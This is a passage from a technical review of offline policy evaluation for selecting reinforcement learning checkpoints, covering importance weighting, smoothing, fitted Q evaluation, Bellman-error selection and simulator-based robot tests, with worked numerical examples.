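Weights can become very large over long episodes. In the example, three As in a row have a weight of 4.1, but twenty have a weight of about 12,000. The average weight is always 1, so the mean squared weight measures how unevenly the weights are spread. For one step it is

$$0.5\times1.6^2+0.5\times0.4^2=1.36,$$

and for $T$ steps it is $1.36^T$. At 20 steps this is about 470.

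The *effective sample size* converts this unevenness into a number of episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and is close to 1 if one episode has nearly all the weight. For the four episodes in the table, it is 1.8. For a large log, it is roughly $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. By this approximation, a thousand three-step episodes have an effective sample size of about 400, but a thousand twenty-step episodes have an effective sample size of only about two.

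A rough standard error for the estimated return is the standard deviation of the returns divided by $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2 points when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 100 and 10 points when it is 4. The evaluator should calculate the standard error separately for every checkpoint, because the logged episodes cover some checkpoints' behavior better than others'.

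A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a higher one can be falsely reassuring. In the twenty-step example, episodes with at least 18 As account for 89% of the mean squared weight, but about four logs in five contain no such episode among 1,000. A typical log therefore has an effective sample size of about 12, when the true figure is about two. The average weight is another check, since in that log it is about 0.8 instead of 1 because the episodes with the largest weights are missing.

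*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) shows a much easier case, based on a randomised trial of the alcohol-reduction app Drink Less. The trial's design fixed the action probabilities, and the estimate weights each decision separately instead of multiplying ratios over an episode. No weight exceeded 2.375, and the selected policy had an effective sample size equal to 58.9% of the decisions. Repeating the selection on 50 splits of the data gave the same policy every time. Policies that responded to the user's state had higher estimated values but lower effective sample sizes, because they differed more from the trial's policy. This trade-off is common because a checkpoint has to act differently from the behaviour policy to improve on it.

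### When the worse policy usually wins

An evaluator using an unbiased estimator can still choose the worse of two policies most of the time. Suppose doctors gave a new drug to one patient in 2,000 and it always works, while the standard drug works half the time. A checkpoint that always prescribes the new drug is better than the doctors' policy. But in 61% of logs with 1,000 patients, nobody received the new drug, so the checkpoint's estimate is 0 and the evaluator wrongly chooses the doctors' policy. If one patient did receive it, that patient has a weight of 2,000 and the estimate is 2, twice the highest possible value. Averaged over all possible logs, the estimate is exactly 1, the checkpoint's true value.

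Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) give a similar example in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*. They call a selection method *unfair* if it is more likely to choose some worse policy than to choose the best one. Even running the policies and averaging their returns can be unfair when one of them earns most of its return in rare episodes, but importance sampling can make the problem far worse.

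In the paper's main example, an agent moves along a row of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 point and sends it back to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where each further move right earns 10 points. One policy moves right 99% of the time and the other moves left 99% of the time. Over 200 steps, their true values are about 1,730 and 198 points. The behaviour policy chose each move by coin flip. With 1,000 logged episodes, ordinary importance sampling ranked the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and the self-normalised version about 95% of the time.

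Effective sample size would not reveal this problem, because both policies' weights have the same distribution. The good policy gets its points from long runs of right moves, which coin flips rarely produce. The log still contains enough information to choose correctly. It includes about 370 visits to the last position on average, so a model could learn that the position is valuable and how to reach it.

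Episode length can also distort the comparison. In another example from the same paper, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. A policy that does well only in short episodes has a true value of 1.39 and a median importance sampling estimate of 0.98. Another that does well only in long episodes has a true value of about 39.6, but its median estimate is 0.01. The weight of a typical 80-step episode is the product of so many small ratios that it is practically zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the short episodes. This would matter for a tutoring program or chatbot, where a bad policy may make people leave early.

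Doroudi and colleagues' remedy is to group episodes by length, calculate a self-normalised estimate within each group, and weight each estimate by how common that length is. The method chose the better policy every time when the long episodes had 20 or more steps. If the policy affects episode length, the evaluator also has to estimate how common each length would be. In a test of this kind, the method was much better than ordinary importance sampling but still usually chose the worse policy when the two policies had similar values.

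They also prove that comparing two policies by importance sampling is fair if

$$w_1^{\max}G_1^{\max}+w_2^{\max}G_2^{\max}\le |J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}},$$

where $w^{\max}$ and $G^{\max}$ are each policy's largest possible weight and return, and returns are never negative. Take two checkpoints with the largest weights from the A-and-B example, and suppose their values differ by 10% of the maximum return. For three-step episodes, the condition requires about 2,300 episodes. For twenty-step episodes, it requires about 20 billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller logs may work in practice, but without this guarantee.

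Self-normalised estimates can also mislead when the checkpoints are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation. Only logged episodes that match the checkpoint at every step get any weight. If the behaviour policy chose all actions with equal probability, the estimate is the average return of those matches. A checkpoint that matches a single lucky episode with a return of 95 would then beat another that matches 200 episodes averaging 70. The minimum coverage that the evaluator sets before scoring should therefore include a minimum effective sample size.

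Doroudi and colleagues point out that doubly robust estimates can also be unfair, because they combine importance weights with a model and either can favour the wrong policy.

### Clipping and smoothing the weights

*Clipping* replaces every weight above a limit $M$ with $M$. Smoothing methods shrink large weights more gradually. When rewards are never negative, both bias the estimate downward but reduce its variance. The table shows the effect on a logged decision with a reward of 1. The checkpoint takes the logged action with probability $p=0.8$, the behaviour policy takes it with probability $q$, and the weight is $w=p/q$.

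| Method | Formula | $w=1.6$ | $w=10$ | $w=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, $M=10$ | $\min(w,M)$ | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.7$ | $p/q^{\alpha}$ | 1.3 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Implicit exploration, $\gamma=0.05$ | $p/(q+\gamma)$ | 1.5 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.1$ | $\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w)$ | 1.5 | 6.9 | 24.0 |

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, introduced the last method for problems with a single decision, such as choosing one advertisement. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate is

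$$\hat J_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w_ir_i).$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary importance sampling. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the variance but increases the downward bias. The bias is at most $\lambda S$ and the variance at most $S/n$, where

$$S=\mathbb E\left[\frac{(wr)^2}{1+\lambda wr}\right]$$

is never larger than the mean squared weight.

Their selection rule is to choose the policy with the highest smoothed estimate. With $m$ candidates, the regret is at most

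$$\lambda S^{\dagger}+\frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $S^{\dagger}$ is the value of $S$ for the best candidate. Suppose there are ten checkpoints, 10,000 logged decisions, $\delta=0.1$, and the best checkpoint has a mean squared weight of 1.36. With the paper's recommended $\lambda$, about 0.033, the regret is at most 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound depends on how well the log covers the best checkpoint, not the bad ones. Smoothing lowers a bad checkpoint's estimate if it depends on a few large weights, so such a checkpoint is less likely to win by luck.

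Sakhi and colleagues tested the rule on 11 classification datasets, treating each label as an action. In each of 110 trials, the candidates were a faulty logging policy, a nearly ideal one, and two learned from the logs. Ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy. Logarithmic smoothing never did, and found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation. This is good evidence for single decisions, but the four policies were very different, which makes them easier to tell apart than neighbouring checkpoints. The theory also doesn't cover doubly robust estimates or episodes with several steps. In reinforcement learning tasks with longer episodes, Yang and colleagues found that ranking policies by a cautious lower bound did not always reduce regret.

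Later work has mostly extended smoothing to other kinds of data or used it for training. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows unbounded rewards, including cases where a few weighted rewards are extremely large. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) handles logs from a system that was repeatedly retrained and redeployed. Each weight uses the probabilities of the version that took the action, so an evaluator needs to record the version with each decision.

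Haddouche and Sakhi also adjusted the formula to estimate a policy's improvement over the policies that produced the logs. On a task with 100 possible actions, training with the adjusted formula raised average reward from 0.406 to 0.455 over ten rounds of deployment. With a single batch of logs, which is closer to offline selection, it raised average reward only from 0.197 to 0.207.

No single way of shrinking weights is clearly best in general. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that exponential smoothing did much better than clipping, but each method had a different training objective, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. An evaluator should use the same method and limit for every checkpoint, then check whether the selected checkpoint changes under other reasonable limits.

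### Which logs suit this method

Reweighting works best when episodes are short, the logging system recorded its action probabilities, and the behaviour policy took every relevant action often enough. Recommendation and advertising systems can meet all these conditions, and they often have very large logs. The method also needs little computation for large candidate sets because, as Tang and Wiens note, an evaluator who has to estimate the behaviour policy can reuse that estimate for every checkpoint.

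Long episodes may still be manageable if the checkpoint is very similar to the behaviour policy. Suppose an earlier version of a language model wrote the logged answers and the new checkpoint's mean squared weight is 1.01 per token. For a 200-token answer the mean squared weight is about 7.3, so 1,000 logged answers have an effective sample size of about 137. At 1.36 per token, the effective sample size would be practically zero.

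For deterministic checkpoints, a common workaround is to *soften* the policy, for example by letting it take a different action 1% of the time. Every logged episode then has some weight, but this can make the data seem more plentiful than it is. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin flip for 20 steps. Matching one episode from the checkpoint takes about a million logged episodes without softening, and still about 700,000 with 1% softening. The estimate is also for the softened policy, which differs slightly from the one to be deployed.

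Yang and colleagues weight each logged step by the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ instead of multiplying ratios over the episode. The same ratio defines coverage. This method doesn't require recorded action probabilities, but the evaluator has to learn the ratio from the data and still needs good coverage.

### Rankings from a deterministic system

A deterministic behaviour policy is the hardest case because the log covers only one action in each situation. Many large recommendation systems work this way. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the logging policy always shows the same ranking and a new policy shows that ranking 10% of the time. If every ranking is worth 10 points, ordinary importance sampling estimates the new policy's value as 1 point, because it counts the other 90% of the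 new policy's rankings as worth nothing.

Existing ranking methods reduce the number of possibilities by weighting each position separately or by weighting only the part of the ranking above a clicked item. These methods still require the logging policy to vary what it shows. Tanaka and colleagues instead use the fact that users click unpredictably even when the ranking is fixed. They weight each item by how likely the user is to click it under each policy:

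$$\hat J_{\text{click}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\frac{p_c(x_i,a,\pi)}{p_c(x_i,a,\pi_b)}\,C_i(a)R_i(a),$$

where $x_i$ describes the user, $p_c$ is the click probability, $C_i(a)$ is 1 if the user clicked item $a$, and $R_i(a)$ is the reward after the click, such as a purchase. If a user would click an item with probability 0.2 under the old policy and 0.48 under the new one, the reward from each logged click counts 2.4 times.

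The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are correct, every item that users might click under the new policy has some chance of a click under the old one, and the average reward after a click doesn't depend on the other items shown. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the click probabilities. If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, the errors cancel. But a deterministic policy may always show similar users an item in the same position, so the click model has to predict how often they would click it in other positions. The log alone may not be enough to check those predictions. A doubly robust version adds a model of the reward after a click, which can reduce the variance but doesn't correct errors in the click probabilities.

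In simulations with six items, the click-based method had lower error than the three existing methods for logs of 500 to 4,000 rankings. It did almost as well with a click model learned from the log as with the true click probabilities, and its error rose only slightly when the reward after a click also depended on the other items. When the logging policy was more random, weighting positions separately worked equally well, so the click-based method is mainly useful when the logging policy is deterministic or nearly so. The paper also reports better policy selection with this method.

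Tanaka and colleagues then used data from the video app Kuaishou, in which nearly every user in a small group had watched nearly every video in a selected set. When both the old and new policies were deterministic, the click-based method still had the lowest error, but its bias was noticeable because users had no chance to click some items under the old policy. The viewing data were real, but the researchers simulated the clicks and both policies. A team using the method on its own checkpoints should therefore first test the click model on past ranking changes by comparing predicted clicks with actual ones.

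## Estimating returns with fitted value functions

Reweighting needs whole logged episodes that resemble what the checkpoint would do. *Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) instead uses single logged steps to learn a function that predicts how much reward the checkpoint would go on to collect. It can therefore combine facts from different episodes, such as how to reach the last position in the ten-position example and what that position is worth.

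### One update at a time

The *action-value function* of a policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average total reward that follows if the policy starts in situation $s$, takes action $a$, and then makes its own choices. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of what comes after:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. FQE turns this equation into a series of ordinary prediction problems:

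1. Split the log into transitions, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation.
2. Start with a function that predicts 0 everywhere.
3. For each transition, compute a target: the reward plus $\gamma$ times the current prediction for the action the *checkpoint* would take in the next situation. If the episode ended there, the target is just the reward.
4. Fit a new function to the targets.
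5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. After $h$ rounds, the function predicts the reward over the next $h$ steps.
6. Average the final predictions over the logged starting situations, using the checkpoint's own first actions.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a log covers three patients who all arrived with a fever. The checkpoint gives a drug to feverish patients and waits once they are stable.

| Patient | Situation and action | Reward | Next | Target, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
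|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fever, drug | 0 | Stable | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Stable, drug | 4 | End | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Fever, drug | 0 | Fever | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 2 | Fever, wait | 2 | End | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Fever, wait | 0 | Stable | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Stable, wait | 10 | End | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With so few situations, fitting a function means averaging the targets for each situation and action. In round 2, patient 1's first target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the checkpoint would wait in the stable state and the current prediction for waiting there is 10. Patient 2's first target is still 0, so the prediction for giving a feverish patient the drug becomes their average, 4.5. That prediction rises to about 6.5 in round 3 and settles at 8.2 with more rounds, which is the checkpoint's estimated value.

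None of the three patients received the checkpoint's whole plan, so importance sampling would give every episode a weight of zero. FQE can still score the plan by joining the start of patient 1's treatment to the end of patient 3's. From the same log, it gives a score of 3.3 to a checkpoint that always gives the drug, so FQE would rank the first checkpoint higher.

Without patient 3, the log would have no example of waiting with a stable patient, but a neural network would still predict a value for it. If it predicted 30, the checkpoint's estimate would be 24.5, although no patient could earn more than 10. In importance sampling, the effective sample size gives some warning of such gaps, but FQE has no built-in equivalent.

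Because each round's predictions feed the next round's targets, errors can also grow without limit. Tang and Wiens prevent this by keeping targets within the range of possible returns. Liu and colleagues reject any candidate whose estimate is more than 100 points above the highest possible return, which catches extreme overestimates but misses smaller errors.

### Why the learner's own critic overrates its policy

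Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy, but the value it predicts for each checkpoint is a bad score for choosing between them. Training moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only by mistake. An online learner would try those actions, and the poor results would correct the critic. With only logged data, the mistakes go uncorrected and spread into the targets for earlier steps.

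Paine and colleagues measured the effect on ten simulated tasks. Four were standard control problems, four used a robot arm, and two used a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom, controlled from camera images. The 256 policies per task came from three algorithms, and each combination of settings contributed eight checkpoints saved 25,000 steps apart. The algorithms trained their critics the same way but used them differently.

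| Algorithm | Use of the critic | Policies per task | Critic's overestimation | Rank correlation after refitting with FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 64 | Least | Above 0.9 on most tasks |
| CRR | Decides which logged actions to copy more strongly | 128 | Middle | Above 0.9 on most tasks |
| D4PG | Trains the policy to take the actions it rates highest | 64 | Most | Low on the humanoid tasks |

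The critics overestimated returns on every task. On the humanoid tasks, their values suggested that D4PG had produced the best policy, when it had actually produced the worst.

The researchers then froze each policy and used FQE to train a new critic for it. The data and the kind of update were the same, but the policy could no longer shift towards actions whose value the new critic overestimated. Overestimation fell substantially for all three algorithms and all three groups of tasks. It remained large for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, probably because those policies had already learned to take actions that the log did not cover, and freezing them could not undo that.

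Rankings also improved. On the humanoid tasks, only D4PG remained hard to rank, which kept the correlation low when the researchers pooled all three algorithms. For behaviour cloning and CRR, regret@5 was generally low, often close to zero, and usually far below the loss from picking the policy of median value. D4PG's regret@5 was often low too. Without a live test to choose among the five top-ranked policies, the loss could be considerably higher.

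### Off-policy classification

Some logs record only whether each episode succeeded. Irpan and colleagues proposed *off-policy classification* for this case in 2019. It still requires a value function for each candidate, but the log only has to supply success labels. Paine and colleagues tested the "soft" version, which scores a candidate by

$$\mathbb E_{\text{successful episodes}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\text{all episodes}}[Q(s,a)].$$

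One way to score a candidate is to take its value function's average on steps from successful episodes and subtract its average on all steps. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.3. A good policy could still succeed after the steps that led to success in the log, so its value function should be higher there. Subtracting also removes any constant error, so a value function that is 10 points too high everywhere gets the same score as a correct one.

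In Paine and colleagues' tests, this score ranked policies less well than FQE's average value in the starting situations on nearly every task. This was true even though the researchers favoured off-policy classification by trying several thresholds for calling an episode successful and reporting the best. They suggest that the value estimates may be poor along failed episodes, where a good policy would behave very differently from the log. Tang and Wiens point out that the method is also limited to tasks with a goal and a yes-or-no reward. It is mainly useful when the log contains only success labels.

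### How FQE compares with other estimators

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test called DOPE. Each task has a dataset and 10 to 96 candidate policies, with each policy's true value estimated from at least 1,000 episodes. One half of the tests is favourable to off-policy evaluation. Its logs cover entire training runs, including failures, and the candidates were trained on those logs. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations, random behaviour or a single expert, and the candidates were trained separately by interacting with the environment. On several of those tasks, the candidates are 11 evenly spaced checkpoints from one run, ranging from random to expert performance.

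According to Tang and Wiens, the results showed that FQE was consistently the best of the methods tested, while the performance of the others varied more from task to task. This only ranks FQE against those other methods, and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still calls the second half of the benchmark particularly challenging, because the candidates may behave very differently from the policy that produced the log.

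Tang and Wiens ran their comparison on simulated sepsis patients, with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 16 versions of a value-learning algorithm and took a policy from each after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds, which gave 96 candidates. They scored these on 10,000 held-out patients and repeated everything ten times.

| Score | Rank correlation | Models to fit for 96 candidates |
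|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | 1,920 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.74 | 1 |
| Simulating patients with a model learned from the log | 0.66 | 2 |
| Doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | 1,921 |
| Learner's own value predictions | Below 0.3 | 0 |

The doubly robust estimate did worse than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it selected was sometimes more than 0.5 points below the best. The learned model's estimates were near zero for almost every policy, but they still ranked the policies fairly well. For every method in the table except the last, the five highest-scoring policies usually included the best policy or one almost as good.

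FQE needs a separate series of fits for each candidate, which can take longer than training the policies did. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest shortlisting candidates with importance sampling and then using FQE to choose among them. With 96 policies and 20 rounds of fitting for each, keeping 24 candidates cut the number of FQE fits from 1,920 to 480, and regret was as low as with FQE alone or slightly lower. The exception was a log of only 500 patients, where importance sampling was too noisy to produce a good shortlist.

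Another test, much closer to checkpoint selection, used successive policies from a single training run as candidates. FQE and the learned model usually had the lowest regret, and FQE's regret fell steadily as the held-out log grew. Twenty rounds of FQE worked best, and more rounds did slightly worse when a neural network made the predictions, perhaps because fitting errors had more time to build up.

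These results come from favorable data. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the log covered nearly everything a candidate policy might do, and no episode lasted longer than 20 steps. Regret was slightly higher when the logs came from a near-optimal policy that took a random action 10% of the time. Real doctors never use some treatments, so their records would cover fewer of the actions a candidate might take.

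### Choosing by Bellman error

Another approach is to test the value function that came with each candidate instead of estimating the candidate's return. It applies to algorithms that learn a function $Q$ and then take the action with the highest predicted value. The optimal action-value function satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

For any function other than the optimal value function, the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation differ for some situation and action, and this difference is the *Bellman error*. If the error is zero everywhere, the function's greedy policy is optimal, so a natural rule is to choose the candidate with the smallest mean squared Bellman error.

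The expectation makes this hard to measure, because the log shows only one outcome of each action. The obvious substitute is the *temporal-difference error*, which uses that single outcome:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

In a deterministic environment, each state and action has only one possible outcome, so the TD error $\delta$ equals the Bellman error. In a stochastic environment, the average of $\delta^2$ is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. This variance depends on the candidate's predictions, so it can change how the candidates rank.

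Suppose an episode has two steps and $\gamma=1$. The first step gives no reward and leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The second step gives a reward of 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

| Value function | Prediction at the start | Predictions in the good and bad situations | Mean $\delta^2$ | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 and 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
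| Too cautious | 5 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

The squared temporal-difference error favours the wrong function. More data would not help, because the numbers in the table are already averages over unlimited data. Researchers call this *double-sampling bias*, since removing it directly would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same situation.

Squared temporal-difference errors ranked the sepsis policies poorly, with a correlation weaker than 0.3. Paine and colleagues also got poor rankings from temporal-difference error, but they averaged the errors without squaring them, so positive and negative errors cancelled out. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the squared version.

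One way to remove the noise is *supervised Bellman validation*, which Zitovsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a model to predict the average target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ from the situation and action, then measures how far $Q$ is from that prediction. In the example, the model would predict an average target of 5 at the start, so the correct function would have no error.

*Batch value-function tournament* (BVFT) averages over groups of transitions instead of training a model. Zhang and Jiang made it into a practical method. To compare candidates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the evaluator puts two transitions in the same group if $Q_1$ gives them nearly equal values and $Q_2$ does too. Each candidate's error is the distance between its predictions and the average target in each group. The evaluator compares each candidate with every other candidate and uses its largest error as its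 score.

If the groups are so narrow that each holds one transition, nothing averages out and the score is just the temporal-difference error. If they are too wide, they combine situations that differ in value. Zhang and Jiang try several widths and use the one that gives the lowest error.

*Identifiable Bellman error selection* (IBES), from Liu and colleagues, trains a model $g(s,a)$ to predict $\delta$ itself and estimates the squared Bellman error as the average of

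$$2g(s,a)\,\delta-g(s,a)^2.$$

If $g$ correctly predicts the average $\delta$ for each situation and action, this averages to $g^2$, the squared Bellman error without the noise. For a nearly correct value function, $\delta$ averages close to zero everywhere, so even a small network can learn to predict this average. Supervised Bellman validation has to learn the full targets, which usually takes more data.

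Zhang and Jiang found that BVFT almost always did much better than raw temporal-difference error on five Atari games and four control problems. But Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed about the same on Acrobot and CartPole, two simple control tasks. They suspect that their BVFT runs used very narrow groups, which would make the methods equivalent. BVFT's advantage may therefore depend on how well the rule for choosing group width works on a given task.

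### A large error and an optimal policy

Even a perfect measurement of Bellman error can lead to the wrong choice. Liu and colleagues give the example of a candidate whose value function is 100 times the optimal one. Multiplying by 100 doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the policy is optimal, but the Bellman error is very large.

Suppose the last step of an episode offers action A, worth 5 points, and action B, worth 4. The first candidate predicts 500 and 400, so it correctly chooses A. The second predicts 4.4 and 4.6, so it chooses B. The first candidate's errors are 495 and 396, while the second's are both 0.6. Selecting the candidate with the lowest Bellman error therefore picks the worse policy, however much data there is.

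The problem goes away if some candidate has a nearly correct value function. Liu and colleagues show that the regret is then at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})},$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $C$ is the worst coverage ratio, $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest squared Bellman error of any candidate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in measuring it. More data shrink $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$. With $H=20$, $C=4$ and a total error of 0.01, the bound is 8 points, which is a weak guarantee if each step can earn at most one point.

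The log must also cover an *optimal* policy, even if no candidate is optimal. FQE instead needs a function class that can represent the candidates' values and a log that covers the candidates. An evaluator usually cannot tell whether any candidate has a nearly correct value function, so FQE is the safer default.

### Control tasks and Atari

Liu and colleagues compared FQE and IBES on Acrobot, CartPole and noisy versions of both that sometimes repeat the previous action. They trained 90 candidates with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value predictions for actions missing from the log.

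With about 1,000 episodes, FQE had low regret when the log covered all the candidates well. IBES improved when the log also contained near-optimal episodes, and it often did better than FQE when there were few episodes. FQE usually failed because it greatly overestimated a single candidate's return, which is enough to ruin a choice by highest score even if the other 89 estimates are good.

This suggested combining FQE and IBES. FQE first picks the ten candidates with the highest estimates, and IBES then chooses among them. The overestimated candidate may still make the shortlist, but so will several good ones, and a small Bellman error is a better sign of quality among candidates that are all reasonably good. The combination performed consistently well and better than either method alone.

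However, the researchers collected the selection data by running a mixture of all the candidates in the environment, which an evaluator choosing offline could not do. The experiment shows how the methods perform with excellent coverage, and the gain from combining them may be smaller on an ordinary log.

The Atari results are much less encouraging. Liu and colleagues first plotted FQE estimates against true scores for CQL policies that differed in training length and in how strongly the algorithm lowered its predictions. They did this with five evaluation datasets. The relationship was weak, and they conclude that FQE was not an effective way to rank these policies. The paper reports 90 policies, but the settings in its appendix produce only 60.

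They then tested selection on the games Breakout and Seaquest. They sampled a million transitions from stored records of an agent's training, trained the candidates on half, and scored them on the other half. One candidate set contained checkpoints from 50,000 to 500,000 training steps, and the other from 550,000 to a million. Each set had 30 candidates, trained with three settings of CQL.

Neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice. In the early Breakout set, IBES tended to pick checkpoints with very little training. Their value functions predicted small numbers, so their errors were small, and no candidate had a nearly correct function that would have produced a smaller error. IBES did better on the later set. The choice of set affected FQE less, but its results varied widely between the five datasets.

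The results from two games and five datasets show that a standard method can fail on a standard dataset that nobody designed to be difficult. The sample is too small to estimate how often selection fails on Atari.

### How both results can be true

Paine and colleagues concluded that offline selection was feasible, even on difficult tasks. Their results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, and much of the difference may come from how widely the candidates varied.

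Suppose FQE's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to the true values. If the candidates' values have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimates and values will have a correlation of

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+5^2}}=0.97.$$

If the values have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same estimator gives a correlation of 0.37. Paine and colleagues included learning rates that differed by a factor of 100 and networks of very different sizes, so some policies were probably far worse than others and easy to identify. The Atari candidates came from one algorithm with two settings varied. Checkpoints from a single run can be even closer in value, especially late in training, so rankings of them will probably be less accurate than those Paine and colleagues report.

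The studies also reported different measures. On Atari, Liu and colleagues reported regret@1, which can be high because of a single inflated estimate. Paine and colleagues reported regret@5, where four good candidates can make up for a bad one.

The amount of data probably mattered too. Each robot-arm log held 8,000 episodes of 400 steps, or 3.2 million transitions, while the Atari evaluator had 500,000. Paine and colleagues' best results also came from algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, and the same estimator struggled with D4PG on the humanoid tasks. But CQL also discourages unfamiliar actions, so closeness to the log cannot explain the whole difference.

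### Tuning the estimator

FQE has its own settings, including network size, learning rate and number of rounds. Zhang and Jiang call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because choosing training settings requires an estimator, which also has settings to choose.

Within one round of FQE the targets are fixed, so the evaluator can compare networks by their loss on held-out data. But the next round's targets depend on the network chosen in this one. Two versions of FQE therefore fit different targets, and the one with the lower final loss is not necessarily closer to the true value.

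Paine and colleagues used the same FQE settings for all ten tasks. They varied only the length of training, and only on the control problems. The rankings changed little, although the estimates for D4PG eventually diverged on one task. Paine and colleagues left open how to choose the other settings. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still used one fixed network design for each type of task because they knew of no clear way to select a design.

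IBES largely avoids this difficulty. Its targets come from the candidate's finished value function and never change, so the network can be chosen by ordinary held-out error. When Liu and colleagues let the method select from 32, 64, 128 and 256 units per layer, its regret was generally no higher than with a fixed size of 32 or 256. A fixed size of 32 did badly in the noisy environments, even with plenty of data.

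Zhang and Jiang propose a method for tuning FQE. They fit several value functions to each policy, using different estimators or settings, then use a variant of BVFT to select the one that best satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy. The method leaves few settings to choose by hand and has theoretical guarantees, but like selection by Bellman error, it depends on at least one of the fitted functions being nearly right.

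A learned model of the environment is easier to check because the evaluator can compare its predictions with held-out transitions. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* trains such a model on data from many environments and estimates a policy's value by running the policy inside it. Testing one-step predictions is only a partial check, because small errors can add up over a long simulated episode.

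An evaluator who can't reliably tune FQE can still test whether its settings change which checkpoint scores highest. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which proposes another model-based estimator, runs every method it compares with five random seeds for each dataset and policy. The evaluator can do the same with FQE and also vary the network size. If the highest-scored checkpoint changes from run to run, the differences between the leading estimates are too small to rely on.

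Practitioners can also test FQE on the behaviour policy, whose value they already know from the log. The estimate should roughly match the average logged return, and settings that fail this test are unlikely to work for a new checkpoint. Passing is weaker evidence, since the log covers the behaviour policy better than any candidate. If several earlier versions of a system produced the log, a harder test is to estimate each version's value using only the data from the others, then compare the estimated ranking with the ranking by actual returns.

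## Testing checkpoints in simulators, on held-out prompts and for safety

The scores described so far come from records of what other policies or people did. An evaluator can also run each checkpoint outside the deployment setting, such as a robot policy in a simulator or a language model on stored prompts. This exposes failures that logs and demonstrations leave out, such as an arm that never starts moving. The main source of error is the difference between the test and the real setting.

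### Simulators matched to a real robot

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test environments for two common robot arms. Building an exact copy of a laboratory takes a lot of work, so they aimed for a simulator just realistic enough to rank policies correctly.

They corrected differences between the simulation and the real setup in both movement and appearance. To match the movement, they replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the real arm's path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up with the same actions. To match the appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects and tuned the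 colour of the arm.

To judge the result, they proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). Rank correlation counts every swap alike, even between two policies that are practically equal. MMRV weights each swap by the real difference in performance:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big],$$

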